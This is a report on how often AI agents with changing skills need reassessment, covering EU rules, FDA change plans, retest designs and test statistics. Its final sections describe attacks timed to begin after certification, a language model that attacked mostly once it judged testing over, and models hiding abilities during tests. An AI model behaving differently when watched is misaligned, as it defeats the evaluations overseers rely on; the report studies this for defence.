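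A developer could therefore schedule new tests for when a new kind of skill becomes widely available. It doesn't have to, because the Code joins the items on its list with "and/or". It could schedule tests based only on dates and amounts of compute, if it can justify this to the AI Office.

Developers must also monitor their models after release. If they sell a product that contains their own model, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, they must monitor the model in that product too. The Code's examples of monitoring include collecting user feedback, analyzing the model's inputs and outputs in ways that preserve privacy, and watching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use. Many public skills are in such repositories, so a developer could look there for skills that add dangerous abilities, but it wouldn't see skills that companies keep private.

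Developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as one already shown to be safe. These evaluators could test new skills without waiting for the developer to do so.

If the lighter tests, the monitoring or a serious incident give cause for concern, the developer must test more widely or in more depth, or do a full assessment.

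#### When a full assessment is due again

The developer must do a full assessment before it releases a model. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. It then reports the results to the AI Office. The report must include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification for accepting the risks would no longer hold. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises in almost the same words to record such conditions.

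Measure 7.6 of the Code sets out when the developer must update this report, and each update required under it needs a new full assessment. The general condition is that the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its reasons for finding the risks acceptable. The text in the Future of Life Institute's copy gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the developer listed in its report has come about.
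- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training or "access to additional tools".
- People's use of the model, or the systems they build it into, have changed materially or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the assessment was materially wrong, or have made much better tests available.

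A *material change* is generally one whose size or nature means that nobody can rely on the earlier assessment without new tests. A skill could be a material change under the Code if it gave a model new tools or led people to use it in a new way. One office's skill for booking plumbers clearly would not qualify. A popular skill that let a model carry out a dangerous procedure probably would, and thousands of ordinary skills might if together they changed what people use the model for. The Code goes further than Anthropic's current policy, which requires an extra analysis between regular reports only for new models.

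If a developer deliberately changes its model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise, the Code gives it "a reasonable amount of time", with no set number of days, after it becomes aware of the grounds for an update. For skills that users write, the assessment will therefore usually come after people have started using them.

Developers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. A developer might argue that new skills change only the agents people build and not the model's own affordances. The mention of additional tools counts against this argument, but Measure 7.6 doesn't specify whether it matters who supplies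 them.

A new full assessment doesn't have to repeat parts of the old one that are still appropriate. A developer responding to a new hacking skill could concentrate on cybersecurity and leave its biology tests as they were, unless the skill affected those too.

The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for changes after the assessment, such as improvements in capability, and for the possibility that testers missed some of what the model could do. It doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and the experiments with skills are little help in choosing a size.

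### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve some changes to a device before the manufacturer makes them. Congress gave it this power in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which under the FDA's guidance for AI software has three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
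- a protocol for making and testing them, including the results that a changed version must achieve
- an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. After approval, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan describes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. For software that finds fractures in X-rays, the plan could let the manufacturer retrain the software every six months on new images from the same types of machine. The manufacturer would have to keep the old version in use unless the new one found at least as many fractures in a fixed set of test images, with no more false alarms.

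This works because the manufacturer knows before release what it wants to change and how to test the result. With open-ended skills, the developer rarely knows either. Nobody could have described the letting agency's skill for urgent repairs when the developer released the agent, and nobody had written tests for the plumber's website. The FDA's plans also depend on the manufacturer making the changes or controlling how they happen, whereas users can install skills without the developer knowing. And a planned change must keep the device within its intended use, while people often install a skill to give an agent a new use.

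A plan could still cover a narrow group of skills. For the letting agency, it might allow new work-order templates if the PDF script finds every field and the agent does as well as before on the fifty test emails. Such a plan would not cover the skill for urgent repairs, because that skill needs web access and permission to send email.

Even a change that follows its plan can cause problems in other systems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. An update that follows a change plan makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. But the developers of the alarm system tested it with the old estimates, so its alarms may become less reliable even though the alarm system itself hasn't changed. Skills that use each other's results could fail in the same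 way, and testing one skill under its plan wouldn't reveal the problem unless the plan's protocol also required tests of the others.

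## Designs for deciding when to assess an agent again

Neither the developers' policies nor the law specifies when an ordinary office should stop relying on an old test result. Several proposals, most of them from 2026, are meant to fill this gap. Nearly all exist only on paper, and the few that have been tried were tested in simulations or on benchmarks. They have the same main parts. An assessment states which configuration it covers and when it expires. Someone records changes and decides which ones matter, testers repeat the affected tests, and the agent works with fewer permissions until it passes.

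### Attaching a result to a configuration and a date

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a register with an entry for each piece of evidence behind a decision to use an agent. The entry gives the claim, the test that supports it, and the exact model, prompts, tools, permissions, memory and other components used in the test. It also names an owner, a review deadline and, if needed, an expiry date. Permission to run the agent can't outlast the evidence it depends on. For the most dangerous uses, Srivastava suggests a maximum of 90 days, with a daily check for warning signs and a monthly retest of the safeguards. For the least dangerous, the maximum is a year. These periods are illustrative and don't come from data.

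A similar proposal for banks, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), adds a machine-readable list of changes that void the assessment early. The list includes more consequential actions, the removal of a critical safeguard, and any change of model or harness that can alter the tested behaviour. When many agents run on one platform, a material change to the platform voids all their assessments.

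*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety argument for an invented company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. The argument's main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months, defined as any death, more than one casualty, or a loss of over $10 million. The claim applies to a stated model version, harness and set of permissions, and any change to these requires new tests before the agent regains its full permissions.

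This was a trial of a method, and the argument is far from complete. The evidence for RobotCorp's main controls is still marked "to be gathered", and Barrett and colleagues admit that they have no derivation for the figure of 1 in 10,000. They eventually changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more safety work.

### Recording changes and deciding which ones matter

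A rule about changes works only if someone notices them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests computing a fingerprint of the agent's system prompt, model, tool list and memory, and tying its login credentials to that fingerprint. Any change would then disable the credentials until someone authorised the agent again. If the fingerprint also covered the skill folders, it would detect every edit to a skill. But this scheme would lock out an agent with memory after almost every job, because each job adds to the memory. It would also have missed the web page that AIR replaced, since no file on the user's computer changed.

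The record therefore has to include changes outside the agent. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026), a benchmark for updating skills, describes each change by its effect on facts about the world, how tools are called, the limits on what the agent may do, and the rules for how it should behave. The plumber's redesigned website would be a change in facts about the world. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) gives the example of a provider renaming a tool's parameter, which can break a skill without warning.

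Most recorded changes won't matter, and retesting after all of them would be expensive. In Srivastava's register, each entry lists the components that the evidence depends on and how strongly. The effect of a change then follows from a table:

| Size of the change | If the evidence depends critically on the component | If the component is relevant to the evidence | If the component is peripheral |
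|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Evidence is void | New test | Check by a person |
| Minor | New test | Check by a person | Nothing happens |
| Patch | Check by a person | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may rely on the evidence for a new decision until testers repeat the test. The evidence can still support the existing permission until a set deadline. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports the claim.

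If the letting agency's consultant had kept such a register in January, then in February it would have correctly voided the finding that nothing leaves the office and kept the one about the PDF script. But the consultant might have listed only the model and the mailbox as dependencies of the test of hidden instructions. Neither changed in February, so the register would have shown no problem with that result, even though the agent had started reading a web page that nobody had tested.

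Srivastava's rules partly guard against this by requiring a retest after any change larger than a patch if an entry lists no dependencies. But an incomplete list looks the same as a complete one. The only demonstration so far uses an invented customer-service agent with made-up test results, and Srivastava states that nobody has validated the method.

#### A change classifier in simulated trading

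Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, automates the sorting. The system stores links from tests to the claims they support, and from those claims to the agent's permissions. When something changes, it follows the links and works out the permissions again. The classifier then puts the change into one of three groups:

- It has no bearing on what the agent may do.
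- It requires a fresh check, but the agent's standing permissions stay the same.
- It alters those permissions.

Shajari also distinguishes between whether evidence is valid and whether it applies. If an agent rewrites its harness, the test of the old harness is still valid but may not apply to the new one. Evidence can also stop applying when the agent stays the same but its surroundings change.

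Shajari tried the system in six scenarios with a simulated trading agent. In one, the market moved outside the conditions that the agent's tests covered. The system cut the largest permitted order from $10,000 to $1,000 and stopped live trading, then restored the earlier permissions when the market returned to normal. In another, someone changed the colour theme of a dashboard, and the system correctly left the permissions unchanged.

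These results show that the software follows its links as intended. They are weak evidence that it would recognise a material change in real use, because someone had already entered the relevant links. The scenarios also left out changes that need a fresh check but leave permissions the same, and agents that learn as they work. Shajari lists missing links and unknown kinds of change as unsolved problems.

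#### Rules from aviation and cars

Aviation engineers have faced a similar question for longer. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes DO-330, a standard for the software tools used in certifying aircraft systems. It has three rules for reusing a tool that has already qualified:

- If the tool, its requirements and its operating environment are all the same, it doesn't need to qualify again.
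- If only the environment has changed, the applicant must demonstrate that the new one is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply.
- If the tool itself has changed, it must qualify again, but an analysis of the change determines which parts of the old qualification still hold.

A change to the tool matters if it affects the link between the tool's output and the goals of the certification, regardless of the change's size. The old qualification lapses unless the applicant shows that it still holds. Under the same rule, whoever installs a skill would have to show that the agent's earlier assessment still holds. At present, users generally assume that it does until something goes wrong.

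Zietsman acknowledges that aviation's methods don't work for AI, because they assume software that behaves the same way every time. An engineer can sometimes prove that two environments are equivalent for a conventional program, but for an agent, a tester can only run many trials in each and compare how often each outcome occurs.

According to Barrett and colleagues, two standards used for vehicles, ISO 26262 and UL 4600, also require new checks when a system is modified. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) borrows the operational design domain from self-driving cars, meaning the set of conditions a system is approved for. For robots, the survey proposes targeted regression tests after minor changes and possibly a new evaluation after a change to the robot's body, its physical abilities or the hazards it creates. Approval of a robot with one gripper doesn't automatically cover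 another gripper, and by the same reasoning, approval of an agent to draft emails doesn't cover sending them.

### Repeating only the affected tests

Once someone decides that a change matters, testers have to choose which tests to run. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for agents in drug development, recommends choosing cases by risk: typical cases, cases at the limits, foreseeable misuse, and rare failures with serious consequences. It also recommends checking the steps between the request and the result, because later steps can build on an early mistake and produce a result that looks sound.

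*Agent Skills Under Change* pairs tasks that a change affects with tasks it should not affect. An updated skill must make the affected tasks work again without breaking the others. For the letting agency's urgent-repair skill, handling emails about burst pipes would be an affected task, and handling emails about dripping taps would be one that should stay the same.

Testers can use records of an agent's past work to reduce the number of new runs. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies changes such as a stricter safety gate (a check that blocks some of an agent's actions). Its method replays past episodes. If the new gate would have changed nothing in an episode, the old result stands. If it would have ended the episode, the company uses a value it chose in advance for stopped tasks. For the remaining episodes, testers need suitable evidence from the log, a rerun from a saved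 state, or a limit on how much the result could differ.

The test used agents working in a command-line sandbox. A log of 7,200 episodes was not enough to decide whether to adopt either of two gates, because both gates let the agent try something else after a refusal and the log didn't show what it would try. Rerunning only the blocked episodes led to the same two decisions as a live test, with half as many calls to the agent. That saving doesn't account for producing the log.

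A new skill is a harder case than a new gate because its description enters the system prompt of every conversation, so strictly speaking it affects every past episode. A sensible compromise is to thoroughly test the tasks for which the agent opens the skill and run a smaller sample of the others to look for side effects.

### Restricting the agent until it passes

An agent can often keep working while it waits for new tests. When RobotCorp's coding agent changes, it can still propose code but can't merge it into the product until the agent passes testing again. The letting agency's agent could likewise draft bookings for the manager to send.

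Shajari describes three possible responses when an agent changes itself. The user can limit it to suggestions or a sandbox, let it keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or let it keep them all if the earlier tests explicitly covered this kind of change. In each case, the user sets a limit on the agent's permissions that the agent can't raise by learning something new.

A cut in permissions must also apply to actions that someone has approved but the agent hasn't carried out. Shajari's system numbers each set of permissions and attaches the number to every approval. In one scenario, the agent tried to use an approval from set 1 after the system had moved to set 2, and the gateway rejected the trade before it reached the simulated broker. A real broker might accept an order between the check and the cut, a case the experiment did not cover.

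Restrictions slow people down. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) warns that overly strict ones eventually prevent a useful agent from finishing its work or bring back constant requests for confirmation. People get tired of these requests and may approve them without reading. The paper proposes setting a fixed limit on the agent's permissions and adjusting them below that limit, and argues that the agent must not control the adjustment.

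#### Withdrawing approval after an incident

Some events should stop the agent before it is tested again. Under Srivastava's default rules, serious actual harm suspends the system until someone reviews it, and repeated near misses require a repair and a retest. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for robots, would make authorisation lapse whenever current performance data no longer support it.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes that a certifying authority issue a digital certificate with an expiry date and a public record of whether it is still valid. The authority could suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident, and regulators and insurers could check its status automatically. This would help a customer who never hears about incidents at other companies. But someone would have to report the incident, and no such authority exists.

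Suspension doesn't undo what the agent has already done. RobotCorp plans to remove everything the agent has contributed since the last verified version, but Barrett and colleagues admit that this can't remove code from robots already sold. An agent that writes its own skills poses the same problem, because another agent may have copied them.

Stopping an agent can also cause harm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. To protect businesses that depend on an agent, *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that emergency suspensions have a time limit and a recorded technical reason, with a chance to fix the problem, appeal and obtain a new certificate. Without these protections, a platform could use safety as an excuse to shut out a competitor's agent.

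### An illustrative agent with thirty skills

In a hypothetical example, an agent has thirty skills, and each changes at random, once every ten weeks on average, so the agent averages three changes a week. Under a rule that any change voids the assessment, an assessment lasts about 2.3 days on average (7 / 3).

If only 5% of changes are material, there are 0.15 material changes a week, and an assessment lasts 1 / 0.15 = 6.7 weeks, or about 47 days. This result depends heavily on the 5% figure, which nobody has measured. The assessment would last 233 days at 1% and 12 days at 20%. The ten-week interval is also a guess, since many public skills never change while others change within days.

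Suppose also that each assessment consists of 300 runs. The table compares six rules. In the two rows with fixed dates, the agent immediately starts using every change. The row for an imperfect classifier assumes that the classifier catches nine in ten material changes and wrongly flags one in ten of the others, and that the agent immediately starts using any change that isn't flagged.

| When testers repeat the 300 runs | Runs a year | Share of time with a stale assessment |
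|---|---|---|
| Before the agent uses any change | 46,800 | 0% |
| Before it uses a material change, with perfect sorting | 2,300 | 0% |
| Before it uses a change flagged by an imperfect classifier | 6,600 | 3% |
| Every 30 days | 3,600 | 26% |
| Every 90 days | 1,200 | 56% |
| Every 90 days, with all updates held back until then | 1,200 | 0% |

Testing every 90 days requires few tests, but the assessment is out of date more than half the time because the first material change usually arrives well before the next test. Holding updates until the next test keeps the assessment current without adding tests, but it delays updates by 45 days on average. That is a long time to wait for a security fix, so a real policy would need a faster route for urgent updates.

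The imperfect classifier would flag about 22 changes a year, of which 15 would be false alarms, and would miss about four material changes every five years. A missed change would go undetected for about 17 days, until the next flagged change prompted a full test. If testers repeated only the tests affected by the flagged change, the missed change could go undetected until the assessment expired. This is a good reason to keep an expiry date, with full tests at expiry, even when a classifier works well.

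Testing every change would cost about $41,000 a year, and testing every 90 days about $1,000, at the 87 cents per run that Yan and colleagues paid in their experiments. Those figures cover only one claim about one kind of failure, and exclude pay for the people who write the tests and examine the results.

### The statistics of repeated tests

The example uses 300 runs because of a standard calculation. If an agent fails 1% of the time, the chance that it gets through 300 independent runs without failing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So 300 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, if n runs produce no failures, the upper limit is:

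p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Srivastava calculates that it takes 29 runs without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Lowering the limit tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many runs. The calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble real work, so testing an agent on 300 versions of the same email would show little about how often it fails on other tasks.

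Good agents will often fail such a test. An agent that fails once in 200 runs, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. The testers could instead allow one failure, but they would then need 473 runs to support the same limit. They have to choose between these plans before they start. If they plan for 299 runs and extend the test to 473 only when they see one failure, an agent with a 1% failure rate has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

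Testing many versions of a skill makes a misleading pass more likely. Suppose a skill's author keeps submitting revised versions, and the agent fails 1% of the time with each. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, so after 14 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. If the test tasks stay the same, the author may also adjust the skill to suit them, which raises the chance further.

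One remedy is to divide the 5% among all the planned tests. With 20 tests a year, each may have only a 0.25% chance of passing a bad version, which requires 597 clean runs instead of 299. With the 156 changes a year in the example, each test would require 801 clean runs, for a total of about 125,000 runs a year costing roughly $109,000.

Another remedy is an *anytime-valid* test, which testers can check after every run and stop whenever they like. One version, which Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, uses, compares a good failure rate with an unacceptable one. Take 0.1% as good and 1% as unacceptable:

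1. The score starts at 1.
2. After a clean run, the tester multiplies it by 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009.
3. After a failure, the tester multiplies it by 0.001 / 0.01, or 0.1.
4. The agent passes if the score reaches 20.

An agent that fails at least 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of reaching the passing score of 20, however long the test continues. Without failures, passing takes 332 runs, slightly more than the fixed test needs. A failure adds about 255 runs but doesn't end the test, so testers don't have to decide beforehand how many failures to allow.

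This protects against errors from checking one version repeatedly, but a series of versions still needs a shared limit on errors. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) applies both ideas to an agent that modifies itself. Each modification must pass an anytime-valid test, and all the tests draw on one fixed error budget. On 52 software repair tasks, the system solved four more tasks with one strong model and five more with another. Those gains came from added search and self-repair methods, so they don't show how well the tests would keep out unsafe changes.

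### Four policies, and who would run them

#### Retest on every change

Reassessing after every change suits an agent whose failures are serious and whose tests run automatically. Software teams already do something similar when they run a set of tests after each edit to their code. This policy needs no classifier to decide which changes matter, so no change goes untested because it was misjudged as harmless.

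*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) proposes a certificate for products covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. It would show that an AI agent keeps testing the product against current attacks, rather than that the product was secure on one date. Such a certificate would stay true for longer, but because it describes a process, a customer would still need the latest test results to know whether the product is safe.

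The employer would normally pay for the tests, since it chooses the skills and knows what the agent should do. A large company could run them on its own platform and share the cost among teams. For the letting agency, $41,000 a year would probably exceed what the agent saves. If every edit is expensive to test, people also have a reason to leave faulty skills unfixed.

#### Retest by date

A fixed date for reassessment is easy to understand and hard to dispute. An office can book an outside tester twice a year without monitoring its agents' skills, and an insurer or regulator can quickly see whether the certificate has expired. The customer pays a predictable fee, and the tester does most of the work.

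In the example, though, this policy leaves the assessment stale for more than half of a 90-day period. It works better for agents that rarely change, or as a backstop to another policy. *Delegation Rights* recommends combining regular reviews with extra ones after events such as the discovery of a new vulnerability.

#### Fixed permissions and monitoring

The letting agency's January settings show this policy at its best, because the block on sending and browsing protected the tenant list no matter what the skills or model did. The harness developer builds the limits once, and the customer only needs to test that they work.

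Limiting what an agent can do makes it less useful to the customer and takes up staff time. An agent can't book a plumber at night if it isn't allowed to send email. Once it has that permission, the limit no longer protects the list, and the office depends on monitoring. A platform can monitor many customers' agents cheaply if their work passes through its servers, but customers may not want it to read their tenants' emails.

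#### Only approved skills

A company can keep a list of approved skills, fix their versions and release updates in batches. The configuration then stays the same long enough for a test result to be useful, which is why the last row of the table does so well. Each skill would go through the admission checks before the whole set is tested. The company's IT department could do this work, or a registry could do it and charge for the tested collection, spreading the cost over many customers.

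Requiring approval limits what users can do for themselves, which was much of the appeal of skills. If the process is slow, people may paste a skill's instructions into the conversation, where the list of approved skills has no effect. Fixing a skill's version doesn't protect against changes to the websites it links to, and the agent can't be allowed to write new skills as it works. These drawbacks seem acceptable for an office whose needs change slowly. A research team whose agent writes a new tool every day would lose most of the benefit of skills, so strict permissions in a sandbox would be a better choice there.

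These policies work best when the platform's operator and its customers divide the testing. The financial-services proposal has a baseline assessment for the platform and a separate one for each agent built on it. The operator could then test the model, the harness and common skills once for all customers, who could test only their own additions and permissions. The operator would have to tell customers about every material change, since otherwise they couldn't know that the baseline assessment was no longer valid.

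### Changes and behaviour that the tests miss

Every design that sorts changes can miss a material change or a build-up of small ones. In the illustrative agent, about 148 changes a year are immaterial on their own. Srivastava acknowledges that the register doesn't model this build-up and suggests a limit on the total. For example, a full test after every 20 immaterial changes would come about every seven weeks.

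Even an unchanged agent may behave differently once the tests are over. Singh studied an attacker who can influence what an agent reads, both during the tests and afterwards. The attacker does nothing until the agent is certified, so the test results are exactly those of an agent that nobody is attacking. If the certificate allows H further tasks without inspection, the expected number of extra failures is at least:

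H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

Here p is the failure rate without an attack, v is the rate during one, and 1 − γ is the lowest chance of certification that testers will accept for an agent not under attack. Suppose the certificate allows 1,000 tasks, the attack raises failures from 1% to 30%, and 1 − γ is 95%. The attacker can then cause at least 1,000 × 0.29 × 0.95, or about 275, extra failures. More or better tests before certification can't reduce this number, because the attacker leaves nothing for them to detect, as was the case with AIR's skill.

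Singh also ran attacks of this kind. In a banking simulation, they caused about two additional security violations in every four tasks after certification. In another experiment, a language model controlled the attack and received only unreliable hints about whether the tests had ended. Its average estimate of the probability that they had ended was 7% during the tests and 74% afterwards, and it attacked mostly after they ended.

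When continued monitoring could permanently revoke the agent's approval, violations fell from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks. Part of that drop came from tasks the agent never got to do, which also left users with unfinished work.

The model might recognise a test and behave better or hide an ability until the test ends. Barrett and colleagues list this as an open objection to arguments that an agent is incapable of harm. Retesting wouldn't resolve the objection, because the model could recognise the second test too. RobotCorp's argument therefore relies more on controls that inspect the agent's actual code, and it assumes the agent may be a better programmer than any reviewer. For an office agent, tests that closely copy real work would be harder to recognise, and limits in the harness would still hold if the model did recognise them.

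Many agents run on private computers where only the user can see their skills. No developer, registry or regulator can require a retest after a change it doesn't know about. Outside services that the agent needs have some control. An email provider, for instance, could demand proof of the agent's current configuration before letting it send messages. But the proof would come from the user's own computer, and a user who controls both the computer and a downloaded model might be able to fake it. No outside service protects the files on that computer, so only limits set by the user can stop an agent from deleting or copying them after a bad update.
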